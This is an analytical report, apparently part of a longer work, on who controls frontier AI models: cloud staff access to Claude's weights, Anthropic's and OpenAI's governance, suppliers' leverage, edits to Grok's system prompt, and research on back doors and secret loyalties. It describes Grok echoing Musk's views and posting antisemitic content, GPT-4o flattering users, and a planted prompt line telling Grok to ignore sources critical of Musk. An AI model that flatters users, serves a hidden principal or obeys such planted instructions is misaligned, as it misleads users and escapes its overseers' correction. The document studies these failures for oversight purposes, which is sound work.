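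Anthropic's employees had offered two defences that are hard to reconcile. If cloud staff are exempt from the policy, their ability to take the weights cannot breach it. But if most of them are not exempt, the company has kept its promise only if the machines would stop them from taking the weights, and it published nothing that would let an outsider check this.

Another objection in the thread concerned Anthropic's staff. Criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, as researchers did to enter OpenAI's code store. If the exemption covers a large share of technical employees, it is doubtful that Anthropic can be highly protected against organised criminals who would use those employees' access.

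### Tens, hundreds or thousands of people

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's original definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others who read the policy had expected it to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed Habryka's estimate. He did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected fewer people to have it there than inside Anthropic.

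After that clarification Habryka lowered his estimate. He thought hundreds of people still had both the opportunity and a motive to obtain Claude's weights, many of them outside Anthropic and with different interests. In a footnote he said the number might be only in the tens, because he did not know whom Anthropic had authorised at the cloud companies. He added that a short list would not be very reassuring if it consisted of those companies' top executives, because they have the strongest motive.

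None of these figures comes from a staff list, and they measure different things. The figures in the thousands are for people who could reach a relevant machine, while those in the tens may be for people with permission to handle the weights. RAND's suggested caps apply to authorised access, so a developer could comply with them even if thousands of technicians work in the buildings where its model runs.

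### Whether having the machine is enough

The size of the group matters less if nobody in it can get anything out of the machines. One commenter made this case about Amazon and any other competently run cloud company. The commenter wrote that Amazon's servers have "zero operator access" and that Habryka was therefore confusing physical closeness to a computer with access to what is on it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs its rented servers on a system of hardware and software called Nitro. In its Nitro documentation, AWS states that no person can log in to the underlying machine, read the memory of a customer's server or open the customer's encrypted storage. It says that maintenance staff, including those with the highest privileges, can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, which are logged and never expose customer data. AWS admits that when a rare fault occurs, its engineers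 cannot examine the machine in place and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate test equipment. This makes the claim more believable, because a company would be unlikely to accept that inconvenience if its engineers could simply switch the restriction off.

The commenter also cited an outside review by NCC Group, a security consultancy, which found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". The finding covers only Amazon's claims, which are mainly about what its operators can do through the system's own controls.

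Habryka replied that hardware has a long record of failing to withstand people with unlimited access to it, and that data centre equipment could not yet do so. He believed a "mildly sophisticated" team with unrestricted access to a typical rack running Claude could obtain the weights in readable form. He based this on his knowledge of the literature and conversations with people in the field, and had no demonstration.

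The two sides were partly talking about different attackers. Nitro is good evidence that a lone technician or administrator can't look at a customer's data. Habryka's scenario involves a company acting against its customer on an executive's orders, with as much time as it needs. Amazon designs Nitro and writes its software, so a customer who relies on it is trusting Amazon as a company, even if it need not trust any one employee. The documentation also covers only Amazon's machines, so it provides no specific information about Google's or Microsoft's.

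### What confidential computing would add

Cloud companies routinely encrypt data while storing it or sending it over a network. But an ordinary processor can only work on data in readable form, which leaves the data exposed during processing. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the data encrypted in memory too, so it is readable only inside a protected part of the chip.

A developer also needs to know that it is sending its weights to a genuine protected machine, which encryption alone cannot show. The chip therefore produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it has started. On his blog mjg59, the security developer Matthew Garrett explains that the customer then no longer has to take the cloud company's word for what is running, because the processor reports it. A developer could keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine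 with the right attestation, so the cloud company would be unable to read the weights even though it held the hardware and the encrypted file.

Anthropic had published a paper on confidential inference, which applies these methods to a model while it answers requests. Habryka cited the paper for what would have to change before physical access stopped being a serious danger. He wrote that most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centres, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not fully follow them. His suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because Anthropic could have privately arranged stronger protection with its partners, and Clinton had declined to discuss them.

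*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay on computer security, questions whether confidential computing can do what its sellers promise. It cites a rule that Scott Culp of Microsoft published in 2000: if a bad actor has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it is no longer your computer. The essay argues that this rule still holds in the cloud, despite encrypted memory and attestation. These protections may still make theft slower and more expensive, and they shift some of the developer's trust from the cloud company's staff to the chip's designers. For the highest of RAND's security levels, Thiergart expects that the cloud companies will have to help build the defences too.

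### The policy after the rewrite

Habryka had suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point, and added that the policy's level of detail had probably been a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he led the work on the new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

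The rewrite changed what Anthropic promises. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it.

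In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Where the old standard named corporate espionage teams, the matching recommendation to the industry refers to individual users and "relatively small teams" stealing weights, which is close to the threat Karnofsky had said he cared about.

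The old exclusion partly survives. Anthropic explains "ASL-3 protections" by linking to its 2025 announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*. A footnote there, which the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, places "sophisticated insider risk" outside the standard and still doesn't define the insider. Habryka's charge that Anthropic was in breach no longer applies in its original form, because the company has since replaced the wording it was based on. But the new wording did not change what a cloud company's staff can physically reach.

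Anthropic's recommendations are much stricter for AI that can automate research. Developers should be able to show that even insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. It plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, but these logs might not show who had opened a server cabinet in a partner's building. Under its recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime also need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic would no longer have to defend Claude's weights against Google, even though Google trains competing models and hosts Claude.

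### Who had which kind of access

The table sets out the position during the dispute.

| Group | Access they had | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff cleared to work on the weights | Use, change, copy and stop, subject to internal approvals | How many there were |
| Cloud staff authorised by Anthropic | Some authorised access to the weights, on Karnofsky's account | Who they were, and whether they could take a copy away |
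| Other data-centre staff | Physical access to machines; could stop individual ones | Whether they could read or copy anything |
| Cloud executives | Could direct staff and stop Claude on their company's machines | Whether a team acting on their orders could copy the weights |

Shutting Claude down is the only kind of access that encryption cannot take away from the cloud companies, because whoever owns a computer can turn it off. A contract may forbid a shutdown, but the developer could enforce it only after losing the service. Using three hosts protects Anthropic against a full shutdown by one company, since Amazon could turn off only the part of Claude that runs on Amazon's machines. More hosts also increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs to copy the weights from only one of them.

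## Founders, investors and boards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon and Google host Claude and together own about 28% of Anthropic, but neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Anthropic had to disclose this arrangement when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The share offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). Its listing documents set out who chooses the company's leaders and what some of its suppliers can demand.

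### Anthropic's five classes of share

In most companies, owning more of the business brings more votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, separates ownership from voting power by dividing the stock into five classes. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept the same classes.

| Class | Main holders | General vote | Other voting power | Claim on profits |
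|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% between them | None | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters | No |

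The general vote covers ordinary shareholder resolutions and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. An investor with 10% of the A shares has 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%, of that vote. Even if every A shareholder voted the same way, they could not outvote the F share. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

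A partner with N shares has even less say. In November, Google paid about $10 billion for N shares, or about 120 million shares at $83 each. These shares carry no general votes, while an A share bought at the same price carries one. N shares generally become A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer could get votes from Google's shares that Google itself can't cast.

### How the founders decide their vote

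The F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose seven members include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president and board chair. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in how the LLC votes the share.

The LLC votes as a majority of its seven members choose, so any four can decide its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Amodei owned only about 2% of the company and the other six had roughly equal stakes. Four members with roughly 8% of Anthropic can therefore win a general vote against all its other shareholders.

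According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the F share's votes split in the same proportions as the A shareholders' votes. The A shareholders would then decide the matter. An investor with 10% of the A shares would gain 10% of the F share's 50.1%, or 5.01%, bringing its total to 10% of the general vote. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six can, so the rule will matter more if a founder leaves.

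The F share lapses if the LLC goes 90 days with no more than two of the original seven founders as members. The founders can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential, so outsiders cannot know who might succeed them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but the F share carries 50.1% of the vote however little equity they own. Contracts published with the prospectus also give Amodei an irrevocable right to vote the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

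### The trust's majority and how to overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It can elect four of the seven directors, although Zinner notes that one of those seats needs an additional approval. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. In October 2026 there were four of them:

- Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
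- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

For much of 2026 the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), reports that a director chosen by the trust resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: the two Amodeis and an investors' representative. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the outcome if the two groups had disagreed. There is no report that they ever did.

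Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, though, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. The directors elected by the trust could then object before another company received a copy.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders' 50.1% covers only general matters, so they apparently also need the employees' E shares. Mowshowitz gives no threshold for employee support in his summary, and a bare majority of staff would be much easier to win over than,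 say, 85%.

By refusing to vote with the founders, employees could stop them from removing a check that employees valued. But employees are not neutral, because the founders run the company that pays them, and many employees own ordinary shares whose price might rise if the trust were defeated. Employees who join a competitor also lose their E shares, according to Rijo, so critics who leave for one can no longer vote against the founders.

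### From a vote to a running model

Suppose all seven founders want to release a model that the four directors elected by the trust consider too dangerous. The founders cannot order the release as shareholders, because in a Delaware company like Anthropic the directors manage the business. They can replace the three directors they elect, but the other four would still outvote them. To release the model, the founders would have to persuade one of those four or ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

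Anthropic's board can tell the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to hold the model back. If he refused, the board, on which he also sits, could dismiss him. He would still be a member of the Founder LLC and could continue the dispute there. At xAI, Elon Musk was both the controlling owner and the chief executive, so an objector would have faced him at each of these steps.

The chief executive needs engineers to carry out the decision by loading the weights onto machines, writing the system prompt and opening the service to customers. One engineer's refusal may have little effect, because a manager can usually ask a colleague. A refusal matters more if only a few people have the necessary permission, or if a large part of the staff refuses together. The cloud company can also decline to run the model.

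Share classes determine who may give orders, but an engineer with the right access can change or stop a model without waiting for one.

### OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but the people below them refused to accept the decision. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Four of the six directors made the decision on 17 November, without needing anyone else's permission, and said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal just before the public did.

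Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay on the board.

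Altman's dismissal was legally valid. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors could have refused to back down and kept their authority over the company, but it would have had hardly anyone left to train or repair its models.

Microsoft made the OpenAI employees' threat to leave believable. It already ran OpenAI's models on its computers and had a licence to much of the technology, so the departing staff could have resumed their work fairly quickly. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said as much in interviews that week. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but together they could offer Altman nearly everything the board controlled except OpenAI's name.

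One crisis is limited evidence about boards in general. OpenAI's directors explained their decision poorly, and the dismissal threatened a deal in which employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. A board with a well-documented complaint might have kept more of its staff. Anthropic's directors have not yet dismissed a founder, so the company's trust has not been tested in this way.

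If they did, Anthropic's founders and employees might be able to use their votes to get what OpenAI's employees got by threatening to leave. Voting would be more orderly, but it would also make it easier to defeat a majority elected by the trust. Threatening to leave would work a little differently at Anthropic, because employees who left for a competitor would lose their E shares, so they would do better to vote before resigning.

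### Microsoft's shares and contract at OpenAI

Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis and gave it up in mid-2024. Most of its current position dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, but it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

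Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gives it rights that its shares do not. Under the terms the two companies announced that day, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft had a separate right to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, and to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This right was to end in 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies did not count weights, model architecture or the code for running models as research, so this deadline did not apply to Microsoft's rights to them.

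Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the two companies amended the terms again. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company.

If OpenAI's directors withdrew a model from sale, Microsoft could complain as a shareholder or sue the directors for breaching their duties. Its licence would also let it ask a court to enforce its right to use the model, whoever sat on the board. New share issues shrink Microsoft's stake but do not affect its licence. The licence covers only what it lists and will expire, but Microsoft can keep its shares and their claim on profits for as long as it likes.

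A legal right to use a model does not guarantee access to it. If a developer refused to hand over the weights, an ordinary licensee might win in court and still spend years without the model. Microsoft is better placed than most because it already hosts OpenAI models, which gives it practical control over those copies as well as a legal claim to use them.

### Whether suppliers have more control than voters

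Anthropic depends on its suppliers for money as well as machines. By autumn 2026 it had $895.4 billion of computing commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September. An A shareholder who is certain to lose every contested vote seems to have trivial influence by comparison.

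Some suppliers also finance Anthropic, with conditions. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", as defined in the contract. In April, Google committed $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked these out in the public copy of the contract, so outsiders can't judge how easily Google could withhold the money.

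These rights mostly let suppliers refuse things. Google could withhold a payment if Anthropic missed a target, and because it owns data centres, it could in practice switch off the machines there that run Claude. It could use either power to appoint a director or rewrite Claude's instructions only by threatening Anthropic's leaders until they agreed. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier that owns more than a tenth of the company would also damage its own investment by doing so.

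Developers can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers, as Anthropic does with its three cloud hosts. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft alone, has signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. But this works only if the remaining suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose a developer gets equal computing capacity from three suppliers and uses 90% of the total. If one supplier cuts it off, the other two provide 67% of the original capacity, so about a quarter of customers' requests go unanswered.

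Anthropic could try to fill a gap in its computing supply at short notice, but this is expensive even without a dispute. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its suppliers are also not fully independent of one another. Broadcom helps Google make its AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the most advanced chips for Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD.

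The listing left Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers' money. Google and the chipmaker AMD together bought $12.5 billion of shares, and Anthropic received the cash instead of having to meet conditions first. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale after expenses, which would cover the $70.7 billion due within the year even if every conditional payment stopped.

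In a sudden dispute, a large supplier could affect Claude more within hours than the A shareholders could by voting at an annual meeting. Over several years, the founders and the trust probably have more influence than suppliers, because they appoint the people who choose the suppliers and decide how to train the next model.

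## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025 an xAI employee changed what Grok could say about Elon Musk, who controls the company, without asking anyone first, according to xAI. The employee needed only the ability to edit Grok's system prompt, not shares, a board seat or access to the weights. xAI disclosed another unapproved edit in May, and in July Grok twice behaved in ways that the company said it had not intended.

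### How one edit reaches every user

Each time a user sends a chatbot a message, the developer's software puts the system prompt before the conversation, and the model responds to the combined text. Once an edited prompt is on the servers, the software includes it in every new request, so a change can affect all users within minutes.

Changing the model itself takes much more work. Engineers have to prepare data, train the model on expensive chips, test the result and load the new weights onto every machine that serves it. Lighter methods still need specialists. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, by finding the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplifying them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts this with editing a prompt, which anyone who can write a clear sentence can do.

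Developers also have good reasons to make prompts easy to edit, because they use prompts for quick repairs. According to Platformer, the writer Drew Breunig found many such repairs in Claude's 17,000-word prompt, including a statement that Donald Trump was president, which had become true after the model's training data ended. A company that makes repairs like this every week will probably let ordinary product engineers make them. RAND's suggested caps would not restrict those engineers, since the caps cover only people who work with the weights. xAI has not said how many people could edit Grok's prompt.

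When Grok gives a strange answer, an employee may have changed its instructions without approval, the owner may have wanted the change, or nobody may have intended the behaviour. Stricter review can stop a lone employee, but it does little about an owner who can approve his own requests, and reviewers can easily miss a side effect they did not foresee.

### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

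Shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users on Musk's social network X found a new line in the model's prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed it. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin blamed an unnamed employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and "hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee had meant to help and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

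xAI removed the line once users complained. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) recorded both the first reports and the reversal on 23 February, but xAI did not say when the employee had added the line, so its full duration is unknown. Babuschkin promised no new safeguards. He thought the system was "working as it should", because users could see the prompt and had caught the problem.

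The evidence supports the claim that the change was unapproved, but almost all of it comes from the company. According to The Decoder, reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. If so, someone may have approved the update without noticing the line, which is a different failure from an employee avoiding review.

By 13 April, Grok's answers no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and instead described the question as hard to settle. The Decoder got the same kind of answer from Grok 2 and Grok 3 however it phrased the question, and inferred that the change was intentional. If so, xAI had deliberately produced a result similar to the one it had earlier blamed on a new employee.

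### May 2025: South Africa

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users and reporters noticed almost immediately because the replies were public and made no sense. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

xAI said nothing for more than a day. It then announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It named nobody. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

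This time xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change" (quoted by IT-Online). It also promised to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI admitted that the person had "circumvented" its existing code review. So a rule requiring approval was already in place, but at least one person could get around it. The company had authorised that person to propose changes, perhaps, but their practical control extended to everything Grok said on X.

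Some people also suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and had often made similar claims, including that week. No published evidence shows that he asked for the edit. An unapproved change remains the best-supported explanation, but outsiders can't test it while the person who made it is anonymous and xAI keeps its investigation private.

### June and July 2025: changes that Musk wanted

Musk publicly asked for other changes to Grok. In June, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in the United States deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. PolitiFact reports that over that weekend the company added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

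The New York Times later measured the effect of such edits, in an analysis summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through the interface for software developers, using prompts from xAI's past versions of Grok. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it answered that the left had. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

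Re-running old prompts is a good way to isolate their effect, though it may not reproduce exactly what users saw at the time. The reporters also tried a business version of Grok that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the slant therefore seems to have come from the prompt, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination regardless of the prompt.

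The same sequence occurred again after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and New England Public Media (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. In early July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was still unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. No internal order from him has appeared since, but a public complaint, a promise and a matching change are strong evidence that the owner wanted these edits. The checks that xAI promised in May would not have stopped the edits, because those checks were aimed at employees acting without permission.

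### July 2025: two behaviours nobody seems to have intended

On 8 July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code had reactivated a set of old instructions. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, which included one about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and one about matching the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies. The company apologised, removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt, again without naming anyone.

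Not everyone accepted that old code was the main cause. The programmer Simon Willison had first suspected the "politically incorrect" line from the holiday weekend, and The Decoder's summary also links the posts to that instruction. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, doubted that a prompt could explain the posts, since similar edits do not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. He thought xAI had also been careless in training the model. In all of these accounts, somebody at xAI wrote the instruction deliberately, but there is no sign that anyone wanted the result.

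Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and users soon saw that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The visible record of its steps showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

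The prompt that Grok repeated to Willison did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked to Musk when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It had already added a note to the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was on its way (quoted in The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views*, 2025). Six days after the release, it also told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The company promised to keep monitoring and make further adjustments.

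xAI blamed no individual for the searches, and an unintended behaviour fits the evidence best. A deliberate instruction would hardly have depended on whether the user wrote "you" or "one", and a company hiding such an instruction would probably not have shown users the searches. But a developer could also train a preference for its owner into a model on purpose, and reading the prompt would not reveal it.

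### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had also released a badly behaved update that April, but through its normal approval process. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had passed automated tests of ability and safety, a review in which experienced staff talked to the model, and a trial with a small number of users, who liked it.

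Some staff testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impression against good scores and satisfied users. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". Its early assessment was that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

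The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The approved update was therefore in use for four or five days, compared with a few hours for the unapproved edit at xAI in May. At the time of the update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

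OpenAI's approval process did not get the mistake corrected any sooner, probably because flattery is harder to notice than Grok's comments about South Africa. The process did leave a record of who had checked what, so OpenAI could explain the failure in much more detail than xAI ever gave about its May edit. OpenAI promised to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had not announced this one.

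### Whether the published prompt is the real one

xAI did publish its prompts after May 2025. By November its GitHub repository held those for Grok 3, Grok 4, the account that replies on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds to requests from software developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found nothing comparable for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but without the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

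The repository was incomplete, though. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website accidentally revealed instructions for characters such as a "crazy conspiracist", which are not among the prompts the institute listed. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes a more serious gap in July 2025: the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, was missing from the history of its published prompts. Anyone relying on the repository that week would have read the wrong instructions. xAI copied prompts there by hand, and Willison urged it to automatically update the repository whenever a new prompt went live.

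One rough way for outsiders to check a chatbot's instructions is to ask it to repeat its prompt, as Willison did with Grok 4. Chatbots sometimes invent text, so the answer is more credible if several differently phrased requests produce the same wording. This method failed with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that appeared to refuse. Willison later thought that a display fault might be to blame and that users could not tell whether it was. Babuschkin had earlier written, in a post that has since disappeared, that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see them.

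They can also run the published prompt and compare the answers with those of the public chatbot, much as The New York Times did with old versions. This would reveal a large political shift, but it might miss one added sentence about a single person or company unless a tester asked about it. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, which makes small changes harder to detect.

xAI seems to have since stopped publishing Grok's prompts. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. By the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page listed the repository's last change as six months old. xAI probably changed Grok's prompts during that time.

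The EU's code of practice for AI developers, which the institute quotes, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report would give a regulator only the company's copy of the prompt. Proof that the chatbot uses this text would have to come from the machines it runs on, for example through the signed attestations used in confidential computing, if these covered the prompt as well as the software. Neither xAI nor Anthropic offers the public such proof, so readers have to trust that the company has published the text it uses.

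## Experiments on back doors and secret loyalties

Users were able to find the line of text that an xAI employee put in Grok's system prompt. A hidden behaviour trained into a model is harder to find because it is stored somewhere among the billions of numbers in the model's weights. A back door is a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions known to whoever planted it, such as a particular phrase in a user's message. Researchers call a hidden behaviour a secret loyalty if it serves one person's or group's interests without anyone else knowing. Most public knowledge of either comes from experiments in which researchers plant the behaviour themselves and then try to find or remove it.

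### Control from outside the chain of command

Suppose an engineer plants a back door in a model and then leaves the company. The board still appoints the chief executive, product staff still edit the system prompt, and the cloud hosts can still switch off their machines. But the former engineer can open an ordinary customer account, type the trigger phrase and make the model do something its developer forbids. The company has authorised them only to use the model, but they can also change its behaviour. They may not need an account if the model will process the trigger while working, for example in a certain customer's files.

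The company can still retrain the model or take it offline, but it has no reason to do so until it suspects a back door or secret loyalty. Once it suspects one, it is better off than a company whose weights have leaked, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the person or body that a secretly loyal model serves its "principal". *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, sorts these models by how many situations trigger the behaviour and by how freely the model chooses what to do. A simple back door has one trigger and one fixed response. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and pick whatever action best served its principal. Researchers have built only narrow versions so far, and it is an open question whether current methods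 could produce a broad one.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider foreign states the most likely to try to plant a back door or secret loyalty, and insiders moderately likely. An outsider can put text on the public web and hope that a developer trains on it, but cannot control whether it gets through the developer's filters. An insider can study the filters and reach the private data used in later training. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention.

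### The argument about AI-enabled coups

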